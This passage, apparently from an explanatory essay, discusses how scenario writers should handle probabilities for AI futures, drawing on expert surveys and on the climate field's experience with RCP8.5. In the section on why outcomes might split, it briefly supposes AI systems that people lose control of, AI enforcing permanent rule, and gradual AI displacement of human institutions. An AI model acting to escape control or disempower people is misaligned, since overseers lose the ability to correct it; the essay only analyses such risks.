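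If each expert is unsure, a scenario writer can reasonably show a central case with a wide range around it. If the experts are divided into camps, the writer should include the future each camp expects and describe what evidence would show which camp is right.

### Why outcomes might gather in the middle

One argument for middle outcomes is that people don't immediately use AI for everything it can do. Firms have to reorganise work, regulators have to approve products, and customers have to trust them. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030, instead of the 6.8 per cent that past trends imply. These would be large changes for five or six years, but far short of ending office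 work.

Slow adoption also leaves time to correct mistakes, but a slow process can still end at an extreme. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes several recent accounts of this kind. In one, by Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually replaces people in work, culture and government without any system seizing control. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and nobody can reverse the process. A scenario set that stopped halfway through this process would show a moderate outcome.

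Jedlička thinks such accounts leave out effective opposition. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse and pushes society towards catastrophe. He argues that people have repeatedly shaped how technologies developed and whether they were used. On this view, voters, workers and governments would slow a slide towards catastrophe, which supports the case for middle outcomes.

But Jedlička does not expect a middle outcome. He thinks that social reactions will make paths branch, reverse or jump, and that the expectation of powerful AI could by itself cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. His example is a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Public reaction therefore keeps outcomes near the middle only if it is proportionate to the problem and comes in time.

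### Why outcomes might split

The best-known argument for two separate peaks is that if AI systems do most AI research, better systems could produce still better ones, speeding up progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces this idea to early theoretical work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

A calculation shows why this could leave the middle nearly empty. Suppose an improvement worth 1 makes another worth *r* possible, which makes another worth *r*² possible, and so on. If *r* is 0.8, the improvements shrink and their total never exceeds 5. If *r* is 1.2, each improvement is larger than the last, and the total grows until something else stops it.

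Outcomes can cluster at two extremes even when a forecaster thinks every value of *r* within a range is equally likely. Suppose there are 100 rounds, physical limits stop the total at 1,000, and the forecaster's range for *r* is 0.8 to 1.2. The total then has about a 38 per cent chance of ending below 20, a 41 per cent chance of reaching the limit, and little more than a one in five chance of ending in between.

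The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant, which critics doubt because easy ideas run out and experiments need chips, electricity and time. If these constraints push *r* below 1 after a few dozen rounds, progress can plateau at almost any level, and middle outcomes become plausible again. The economic model of Korinek and colleagues reflects this view, since physical work limits research even in the model's extreme case.

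Researchers were divided on how quickly AI would speed up technological progress. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 of them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument was likely to be broadly right, 47 per cent thought it unlikely, and the rest gave it about an even chance. Other respondents estimated the chance that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after high-level machine intelligence arrives. Their median estimate was 20 per cent within two years of its arrival and 80 per cent within thirty. Many who doubt a sudden explosion apparently still expect a very large acceleration eventually.

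A second argument is that some outcomes, such as extinction, are permanent. A government or company with far better AI than anyone else might also be able to stop rivals from ever catching up, and people who lost control of an AI system might be unable to regain it. A moderate future can still turn into one of these permanent outcomes.

Even a small annual chance of entering a permanent state adds up. At 1 per cent a year, the chance that the world has entered one is 4 per cent after four years and 63 per cent after a hundred. On this argument, middle outcomes are temporary.

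The weak point is the assumption that the risk stays constant. If it started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade as people learned to manage the technology, the total chance over all time would be only about 18 per cent. The dispute depends largely on whether safety measures and institutions improve faster than AI creates new dangers. It is also hard to know whether a state is permanent. Many regimes that expected to last for ever have fallen, although none had an AI system to enforce its rule.

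Both arguments are stronger over longer horizons, whereas slow adoption matters most in the next few years. A writer can therefore expect a middling 2030 and an extreme 2100 without contradiction. The British and OECD sets end in 2030, the period for which the case for including a central scenario is strongest.

### A centre that moves

The central forecast has also changed a great deal. In every edition, AI Impacts has asked two very similar questions: when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do every *occupation*. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance for each question, with figures from Grace and colleagues for the first three editions and from Portfolio for the last.

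| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for tasks moved 18 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024, when it was only 18 years away. The forecast date for occupations first moved 28 years later and then 66 years earlier. The two questions describe nearly the same event, but their answers in 2024 were still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain a similar gap in the earlier editions.

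Researchers came to expect AI sooner, but they did not come to expect more extreme results. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for AI outperforming humans at all tasks moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run effect fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

AI has already advanced faster than some central forecasts, especially in mathematics. In 2025, only 23 per cent of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that AI would solve nearly all the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030, but GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest tier in September 2026. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times was reporting that people were using AI to answer mathematical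 questions that had been open for decades.

Other forecasts proved too early. Researchers in the later surveys expected 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 to take longer than the first group had expected. Kokotajlo also pushed back his median forecast for artificial general intelligence by a year while he was working on *AI 2027*. In December 2024, Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Playtech reported that only 5.9 per cent of researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 thought that AI far better than the best experts in a wide range of fields already existed.

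The forecasts that AI overtook were about what it can do. The argument for middle outcomes depends more on how quickly people adopt AI, and the main forecasts of adoption are for dates that have not yet arrived. For example, the institute's median expert expects self-driving cars to make 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024, while its median superforecaster expects 8 per cent.

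## Whether to attach probabilities

Surveys can supply probabilities for AI outcomes, but many scenario writers choose not to publish any. The British office gives none for its five scenarios, and Anthropic's Economics team gives none for its three. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, asks hundreds of people to assign probabilities to the scenarios it writes.

Climate researchers had the same argument in the journal *Nature* in 2001, over a set of emissions scenarios whose authors had refused to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that governments cannot judge how serious a danger is without some idea of its likelihood, and that readers will guess if the experts stay silent. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that societies do not behave like physical systems that scientists can measure repeatedly.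 They feared that numbers built from expert opinion would hide the uncertainty.

### Reasons to leave them out

Under deep uncertainty, the list of outcomes may be incomplete. Probabilities that add up to 100 per cent across five scenarios leave nothing for a sixth that nobody thought of. A writer can partly fix this by reserving some probability for "none of these", but nobody has a good way to decide how much.

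Outcomes also depend on people's choices, including readers' own. If the British office told ministers that Take-Off had a 5 per cent chance, the figure would include a guess about what the ministers themselves would do. The office's rule against including new British policy avoids this guess, but the scenarios then assume that Britain adopts no new policy, which the office itself thinks unlikely.

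This is a better reason to state the condition behind a probability than to withhold the probability. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress would be if, by the end of 2026, the United States began a "Manhattan Project for AI" costing about $120 billion a year. People can also forecast the choices themselves. Nearly 72 per cent of the economists wanted the government to pay for retraining workers whose jobs AI threatens, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study (2026), they gave such a programme only a 10 per cent chance.

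A single probability can suggest false precision. The economists gave slow AI progress an average probability of 38.6 per cent, but a quarter of them put it at about 17 per cent or less and another quarter at 60 per cent or more. A scenario set that printed only the average would hide that disagreement. But leaving out probabilities altogether would hide the fact that most of the economists thought rapid progress unlikely, with three quarters of them putting it at 20 per cent or less.

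### What readers do without numbers

A reader who sees no probabilities still has to decide how seriously to take each scenario. In a 2008 review of energy and emissions forecasts, Granger Morgan and David Keith warned that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to think of other ways to reach the same result. If they are right, readers will tend to give the most weight to the best-written scenario in a set.

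The number of scenarios also affects the probabilities people give them. When people divide 100 per cent among the outcomes on a list, they lean towards equal shares, so grouping the same outcomes differently changes their answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this partition dependence in a 2005 paper, and suggested that people start from an equal split and then adjust too little for what they know. They found the effect in five studies, both with separate events and with ranges of a single quantity. People who knew more about a subject showed less of it, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

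Suppose a reader believes that AI has a 30 per cent chance of stalling, a 60 per cent chance of moderate progress and a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. In a simple model, the probability the reader states for each scenario is 70 per cent of the believed probability plus 30 per cent of an equal share. With three scenarios, the equal share is 33.3 per cent, so the reader states a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 33.3).

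Now the writer splits catastrophe into two scenarios, one about misuse and one about loss of control, and the reader thinks each has a 5 per cent chance. With four scenarios, the equal share is 25 per cent. Each catastrophe scenario gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25, or 11 per cent, so together they get 22 per cent. The last column shows the result of splitting the moderate scenario instead.

| | Belief | Three scenarios | Catastrophe split in two | Moderate split in two |
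|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 30% | 31% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Moderate | 60% | 52% | 49.5% | 57% |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 17% | 22% | 14.5% |

The reader's beliefs about AI are the same in every column. The 30 per cent weight is invented, but any positive weight produces the same pattern. The proportional effect is largest for the least likely outcomes.

A scenario set without probabilities can still influence the probabilities readers assign. A reader who weighs all five British scenarios of 2026 equally gives Take-Off a 20 per cent chance. In 2023, the same reader would have given a largely benign future no chance, because the office had written no such scenario. Writers who decline to give probabilities should at least check what equal weighting would imply, and say so if they don't believe the result.

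Partition dependence is also a reason to doubt the probabilities that surveys collect, since respondents assign them to a list of options. A survey team can measure the effect by giving different lists to different groups, but someone reading a finished scenario set cannot.

### Slow, moderate or rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how hard it is to ask the question well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. One question described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030.

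| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all jobs that take up to five days | Beats every human freelancer |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Makes rapid but incremental advances with human assistants | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after ordinary editing | Good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize |
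| Home robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home, about as well as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as reliably as a professional and cost no more than a professional's pay. It did not have to be in use.

The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent, leaving 49 per cent for the moderate one. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised three objections to those figures.

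One criticism was that even the slow scenario assumed ambitious progress. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose, and the list might have drawn respondents towards faster progress. Bouchard wanted the lowest option to describe little or no progress, and later pointed out that forecasts on the site Metaculus put the arrival of a reliable household robot in mid-2032.

An author of the panel's report replied, speaking for himself and not for the institute. He said the question was not meant to capture extremes, meaning outcomes slower or faster than the three descriptions. He said more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and made the answers worse, and that other questions covered the full range. Some respondents had also made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow level in 2025.

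Both sides had a point, because the slow scenario combines abilities that have developed at very different speeds. METR's test tasks are not freelance jobs, but after its 16-hour result of May 2026, the software part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious. The household robot still might. A respondent who foresaw this mixture would have had to decide how much weight to give progress in software relative to progress in robotics.

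A commenter who had recommended a large grant to the institute found the results reassuring. The commenter reasoned that respondents had given the slow scenario little weight, so they evidently did not find it too demanding as a lower limit. Bouchard replied that a high figure for the slow scenario could equally have been taken as proof that respondents saw past the wording. Bouchard is right, because only a second version of the question, with a different list, can show how much the list matters. The report's author said the panel was running such tests.

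### "Best matching" and shares of a panel

The question asked which scenario would *best match* the world in 2030, but the institute's announcement left those words out. Suppose a forecaster rates AI progress on a scale from 0 to 10, with the slow scenario at 3, the moderate one at 5 and the rapid one at 9. The rapid scenario is then the best match for any result above 7. If the forecaster gives results above 7 a 20 per cent chance and results of 9 or more a 5 per cent chance, the rapid scenario has a 20 per cent chance of being the best match, but the chance that AI does everything in its description is at most 5 per cent.

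A newspaper that printed the 20 per cent beside a list of prize-winning novels and new cancer cures would overstate the forecast at least fourfold. The slow scenario has the reverse problem, since its share includes every future in which AI does worse than the scenario describes. The report's author accepted this objection and agreed to add the missing words.

Bouchard's third, more basic objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may think the candidate has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and nobody can work out the second number from the first.

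For example, an expert might think there is a 20 per cent chance that 90 per cent of the panel will vote for rapid, and an 80 per cent chance that 10 per cent will. The expected share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 per cent, although the expert sees only a 20 per cent chance that rapid wins the vote. Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading it, and thought his mistake was decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

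The institute asked about votes because it can count them and reward the people who predict them best, whereas nobody can objectively mark a forecast of "rapid progress". The institute could also have asked directly about probability, which would have been easier to understand.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and its announcement. Both now state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The old reading still appears in a summary of the panel by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger. The summary gives the corrected sentence but later says the average expert sees "only a 23% chance" of a rapid world.

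### The economists' answers

Karger and colleagues used the same three descriptions but asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice in 2030. They collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 52 AI industry and policy experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| 38 superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
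| 401 members of the public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The panel's earlier 23 per cent is an expected share of votes and came from different people, so the economists' 14 per cent does not show that experts had come to think rapid progress less likely. In February 2026 the institute also put the scenarios to its regular panel. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the median economist in the separate study. Karger and colleagues think that the make-up of the groups or the timing could explain the gap. A scenario writer who wanted "the economists' probability" of rapid AI progress could therefore have reported either 10 or 20 per cent, depending on which group they chose.

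The economists' study has other weaknesses. The survey took about eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The question also showed respondents the panel's earlier averages of 30, 48 and 22 per cent, correctly described as expected shares. The economists' average for the moderate scenario was within a percentage point of the panel's. That could be a coincidence, since their averages for the other two scenarios differed widely from the panel's.

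Partition dependence could matter most for the smallest number. If the economists leaned towards equal shares as strongly as the invented reader did, a real belief of about 6 per cent would produce an answer of 14 per cent. Measuring how strongly they leaned would require asking more than one version of the question. The 14 per cent is still useful evidence that economists, like every other group, thought rapid progress the least likely of the three scenarios, but it would be unwise to base a cost-benefit calculation on the exact figure.

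### Ranges, complete bins and conditional forecasts

Scenario writers can avoid the worst of these problems and still give probabilities. The easiest improvement is to print a range. For example, a report could say that the middle half of the economists gave slow progress a probability of 17 to 60 per cent and rapid progress 7 to 20 per cent. A planner can then test whether a decision changes anywhere within the range. The OECD took a partial step by reporting which of its four scenarios was closest to its experts' expectations.

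A published range for a measurable quantity should come with a separate figure for catastrophe. Karger and colleagues asked for the tenth, fiftieth and ninetieth percentiles of economic growth, and told respondents to enter −100 per cent if human economic activity had ceased. One economist entered that figure as the tenth percentile for 2050, because they saw at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The median economist's tenth percentile was growth of 0.4 per cent a year, so readers who see only the median range will not know that some respondents' ranges included the end of the economy.

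A second improvement is to attach probabilities to bins, or ranges of outcomes, and use each story to illustrate a bin. A detailed story has almost no chance of coming true as written, but a set of bins can cover everything that might happen. A writer could sort outcomes for 2030 by the longest software task that AI completes half the time: less than a week of human work, a week to a year, or more than a year. Every outcome, including stagnation, falls into exactly one bin, and in 2030 somebody can check which one.

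Partition dependence persists when a survey uses bins. A careful researcher would give half of the respondents a different set of bins and compare the totals, or ask for percentiles so that respondents choose their own boundaries.

Writers who will not give probabilities can use conditional forecasts, asking experts what would happen in each scenario and leaving readers to weigh the scenarios. The median economist in the study by Karger and colleagues expected the American economy to grow by 2.0 per cent a year to 2030 if AI progress was slow, 2.6 per cent if it was moderate and 3.3 per cent if it was rapid. Weighting these by the economists' own probabilities gives about 2.5 per cent, which matches their overall forecast, though the calculation is approximate because medians do not average exactly. A reader who gives rapid progress 60 per cent, moderate 30 and slow 10 gets 3.0 per cent,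 so quadrupling the probability of rapid progress adds only half a percentage point to expected growth.

The dispute over 14 or 23 per cent may matter less for forecasts of economic growth than it seems to. Karger and colleagues measured where the uncertainty in the experts' growth forecasts for 2030 came from. The difference between the rapid scenario and the other two accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance. Individual experts' uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 79 per cent, and disagreement between experts about the same scenario accounted for the other 16. The calculation probably understates the role of the rapid scenario somewhat, because it capped growth at 10 per cent a year and some experts had forecast much more.

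Probabilities apply only to the set of scenarios for which people gave them. The economists' 39, 47 and 14 per cent do not carry over to Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme cases, because "rapid" describes what AI can do, while "extreme" describes what it has already done to the economy. Five years at 3.3 per cent growth instead of 2.0 makes an economy only 6.5 per cent larger, while Anthropic's extreme case puts GDP 32 per cent above the path without AI. Most of the economists who thought rapid progress possible were not forecasting anything close to that, so their 14 per cent is very weak evidence of how likely the extreme case is.

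## What climate research learned from its highest scenario

Climate researchers have published scenario sets without probabilities since 2000, and one scenario, RCP8.5, shows how readers can mistake an extreme case for a forecast. It describes a century of very high greenhouse gas emissions. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many scientists came to call it "business as usual". In 2026 the researchers who write the standard scenarios stopped including emissions that high because they judged them implausible, and President Donald Trump announced that the projections had been wrong.

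### From a story to a temperature

A climate scenario begins with a story about population, economic growth, technology and policy. Researchers turn the story into numbers with an integrated assessment model, which calculates how much energy and land people will use and how much greenhouse gas they will emit each year. An Earth system model then simulates how the atmosphere, oceans and land respond to those emissions. Other researchers use the resulting temperatures and rainfall to estimate the effects on harvests, cities or coral reefs.

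These simulations take so much computing time that modelling centres can run only a few scenarios. The centres therefore agree on a common set, which also lets them compare results. The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES) supplied one in 2000, and that set prompted the exchange in *Nature* over probabilities. The representative concentration pathways (RCPs) followed in the early 2010s and the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) in 2017.

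The 8.5 in RCP8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, the amount by which human emissions change the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The other three pathways in the set reach 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0. The SSPs combine five stories about society with forcing levels like these, so SSP5-8.5 pairs the fifth story, "fossil-fuelled development", with a forcing of 8.5.

The newest scenario set is for CMIP7, the seventh phase of a project in which climate modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the highest scenario of each generation through one simple climate model, so the differences in warming come from the emissions, not from changes in climate modelling. Warming is relative to 1850–1900.

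| Set | Highest scenario | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES | A1FI | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.1 °C |
| RCP | RCP8.5 | 4.9 °C | 3.7–6.5 °C |
| SSP | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.2 °C |
| CMIP7 | High | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave slightly lower figures, which are averages for 2081–2100. According to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), the IPCC's 2013 report estimated warming of 4.3 °C under RCP8.5, with a "likely" range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C. Its next report estimated 4.4 °C under SSP5-8.5, with a "very likely" range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C. The ranges are about equally wide, but the IPCC was more confident in the second, because "likely" means a probability of at least two thirds and "very likely" means at least nine tenths.

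### How a high case became the default

RCP8.5 looked less extreme when it appeared in 2011 than it does now. Global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30 per cent in a decade and coal use by nearly 50 per cent, while clean energy was still expensive in most countries. The designers placed the scenario at roughly the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios, meaning those without any climate policy, that other researchers had published.

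The designers of RCP8.5 were ranking published scenarios, which nobody had written to be equally likely, so the 90th percentile of that ranking is not the P90 of a probability distribution. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* makes this point. If one team had published twenty more coal-heavy variants, the 90th percentile would have risen even though the world's prospects were the same.

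"Business as usual" can mean that governments adopt no climate policy, or that present trends continue. Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the American National Academy of Sciences, defended the label for RCP8.5 as "100% accurate" because the scenario has no climate policies. Heins reproduces their response in *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science*. Field and McNutt were right by the first definition, but many futures without climate policy are possible, and RCP8.5 was near the top of the range.

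The make-up of the set added to the confusion. For example, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reefs, describes RCP2.6 as ambitious, RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 as moderate reductions, and RCP8.5 as business as usual. Its readers see only one future in which governments don't act, so the highest scenario becomes the default. According to Pielke's *How Could the IPCC Make an Error this Large?*, the designers had advised researchers to use several baselines, from RCP4.5 to RCP8.5. Showing a low, a middle and a high world without climate policy would have made it harder to mistake the highest scenario for the default.

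Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, has also tried to measure how widely researchers used it. *The Great Climate Science Swindle Goes On* (2025), published on the conservative website Hot Air, reports his figure of 17,000 articles on Google Scholar for 2018 to 2021. This suggests that the scenario was very familiar, but it is weak evidence of misuse, because such a search also finds papers that criticised RCP8.5 or treated it as a high-end case.

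Much of the misuse was probably innocent. Matthew Burgess, who has published on the problem with Pielke, writes in Guided Civic Revival's *Thank you for your attention to this (RCP8.5) matter* that researchers who study climate impacts often use a scenario without knowing its assumptions. Fisheries scientists were surprised when he explained them. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) compares the situation to breast cancer research, where almost 900 publications relied on a cell line that was really skin cancer, nearly 250 of them after the mistake was known. The comparison is too harsh, because the wrong cell line makes a breast cancer study worthless, while a correctly labeled study of RCP8.5 is still informative about very high emissions.

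### Unlikely, or on track?

RCP8.5 depends on coal. A 2017 paper calculated that the world would have to burn five times as much coal by the end of the century and called this "exceptionally unlikely". Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then grew more slowly. Over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

The argument reached a wide audience in January 2020, when Hausfather and Peters published *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature* asking researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. One worry, Scientific American reported, was that unreasonable scenarios could make the Paris Agreement's goals seem less achievable than they were.

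Some climate scientists were unimpressed. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected to the suggestion that continued burning of fossil fuels would probably bring only 3 °C of warming, when the usual range was 3 to 5 °C. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not think the change would be very substantive (Gavin (2020), *BAU wow wow*).

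Later that year Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 by arguing that it closely tracked the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Cumulative emissions matter most for warming, so this was a reasonable test. But two paths with the same total can have different trends. Suppose one country's annual emissions rise steadily from 36 to 44 tonnes over five years while another's stay at 40. Each emits 200 tonnes in total. If the trends continue, the first will emit 250 tonnes over the next five years and the second 200. Critics who applied the same test to the newer scenarios found that SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0 matched near-term cumulative emissions much better than SSP5-8.5 did.

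Few of the people involved now think RCP8.5 is likely, but they disagree about whether it was ever plausible. Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since ruled it out by curbing emissions. Burgess thinks it was always implausible because of how much coal it assumed the world would burn, and that scientists who credit only technology and policy for ruling it out are trying to save face.

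Hausfather's estimate lies between the two. Median warming is about 1.7 °C lower under current policies than under SSP5-8.5. He attributes about 0.7 °C of the difference to progress, and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been particularly likely. Treating that scenario as the expected path therefore exaggerated the danger at first, and would now exaggerate how much climate policy and cheap clean energy have achieved.

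### The scenarios of 2026

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven new scenarios, each named after its emissions. The warming figures are Hausfather's estimates, because the full climate model runs are not finished.

| Scenario | What happens to emissions | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
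|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, as governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 °C | 2.1–4.0 °C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 °C | 1.7–3.3 °C |
| Low | Cuts that probably keep warming below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.7 °C |
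| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of CO₂ from the air | 384 | 1.7 °C | 1.2–2.5 °C |
| Very Low | As low as plausible | 310 | 1.6 °C | 1.1–2.5 °C |

The highest scenario now has about half the cumulative emissions of SSP5-8.5, which puts it between SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0, in the middle of the old range. Van Vuuren and colleagues attribute the change to cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emission trends. They also raised the bottom of the range, because emissions did not start falling in 2020 as the old lowest scenario had assumed. Median warming estimates for 2100 now span 1.7 °C across the scenarios, compared with 3.2 °C for the SSPs.

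Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood. They give no probabilities, because estimating them requires subjective choices that many researchers do not share. But they say they expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than the ones between them, which helps keep readers from mistaking High for a forecast.

The set has no central scenario in the sense of a mean, median or mode. The Medium scenario is a benchmark for measuring what stronger or weaker policy would do, and its designers say that it "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario". In the High scenario, governments abandon policies they already have, so it is not a baseline of the old kind.

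Pielke thinks Medium is too high to be a best guess. In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, he starts from 1,318 published scenarios and keeps those whose emissions growth roughly matches the observed rate and the rate projected to 2050. The median warming among them is 2.1 °C, and of the new scenarios only Medium-to-Low falls within the group. The median depends on which projection he uses, and rises to 2.7 °C if emissions stay near today's level. His method also has the same weakness as the one that produced RCP8.5, because a median across published scenarios is not the median of a probability distribution.

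The new High scenario also has doubtful assumptions. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, Pielke considers its rise in coal use, to 1.5 times the 2025 level by 2100, extreme but plausible. But he objects to the assumption that carbon emissions per unit of energy, which have fallen for more than a century, stop falling after 2050. By 2100 they are about a quarter higher than the long-term trend implies. He also points out that the designers published no formal analysis of plausibility.

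The scenario designers disclose that all seven scenarios leave out the damage climate change would do to economies and societies, because impact researchers add it later and would otherwise count it twice. The High scenario is therefore plausible only if more than 3 °C of warming does not disrupt the growth that causes the warming.

### Moderate emissions, extreme warming

Lowering the highest emission pathway did not remove extreme warming from the range of outcomes, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide. Deutschlandfunk's *Worst-Case-Szenarien* gives the IPCC's best estimate that doubling the concentration eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The range extends further above the best estimate than below it, so the distribution has a longer tail on the hot side.

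This uncertainty is larger than the gap between neighbouring scenarios. The medians for Medium and High differ by 0.4 °C, but the range within Medium spans 1.7 °C. Medium emissions have a 5 per cent chance of causing at least 3.9 °C of warming, well above the median for High.

In a rough calculation that assumes the upper half of each range follows a lognormal distribution, the chance of more than 4 °C of warming in 2100 is about 14 per cent under High, 4 per cent under Medium and almost zero under Low. If a planner gives High a 10 per cent chance, Medium 60 per cent and Low 30 per cent, the total chance of more than 4 °C is just under 4 per cent. About three fifths of that comes from Medium, so a planner who discarded High as too unlikely would still face most of the extreme risk.

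The new experiments represent more of this uncertainty than the old ones. Earlier climate models all received the same concentrations of carbon dioxide. In CMIP7, models that can calculate how much carbon dioxide the oceans and forests absorb will start from emissions instead. If warming weakens that absorption, their results will include the extra carbon dioxide.

Headline figures can hide the same uncertainty. Deutschlandfunk reports a United Nations estimate from October 2026 that current policies lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. Hausfather's 2.9 °C for Medium is a median, whereas the United Nations gives a two-thirds chance of staying below 2.8 °C, so the two figures are less alike than they look. The United Nations also gives a 10 per cent chance of more than 3.4 °C. Printing this beside the headline figure takes one line and shows readers that there is a tail.

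The end date matters too. Temperatures under High keep rising after 2100, and around 2150 they reach the level earlier projected for 2100, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. About 60 per cent of Hausfather's simulations of High pass 4 °C by then.

### A retired scenario in politics

American conservatives campaigned against RCP8.5 for several years before it was dropped. Project 2025, a policy programme that the Heritage Foundation published in 2023 for a second Trump term, proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including RCP8.5. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards that called the government's use of the scenario misleading. The order said that RCP8.5 assumed more coal than the world could recover, and it correctly noted that scientists had warned against presenting the scenario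 as a likely outcome.

On 16 May 2026, a few weeks after the new scenarios appeared, Trump wrote on social media that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC did not develop RCP8.5 and had admitted nothing, and that a scenario is not a prediction. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, adds that the revision was scheduled and partly reflected progress in moving away from fossil fuels. Newspapers and broadcasters repeated the claim, and some said that scientists had "quietly" changed their scenarios, although the process had included public review.

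Trump's post would have been false whatever scientists had called RCP8.5, but years of calling it "business as usual" made the post easier to believe. If readers think a scenario is the forecast, they will take its withdrawal as an admission that scientists were wrong. Writers can reduce this risk by explaining in advance that they will revise the range of scenarios regularly, and what evidence would change either end of it.

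### Planning for the tail without calling it likely

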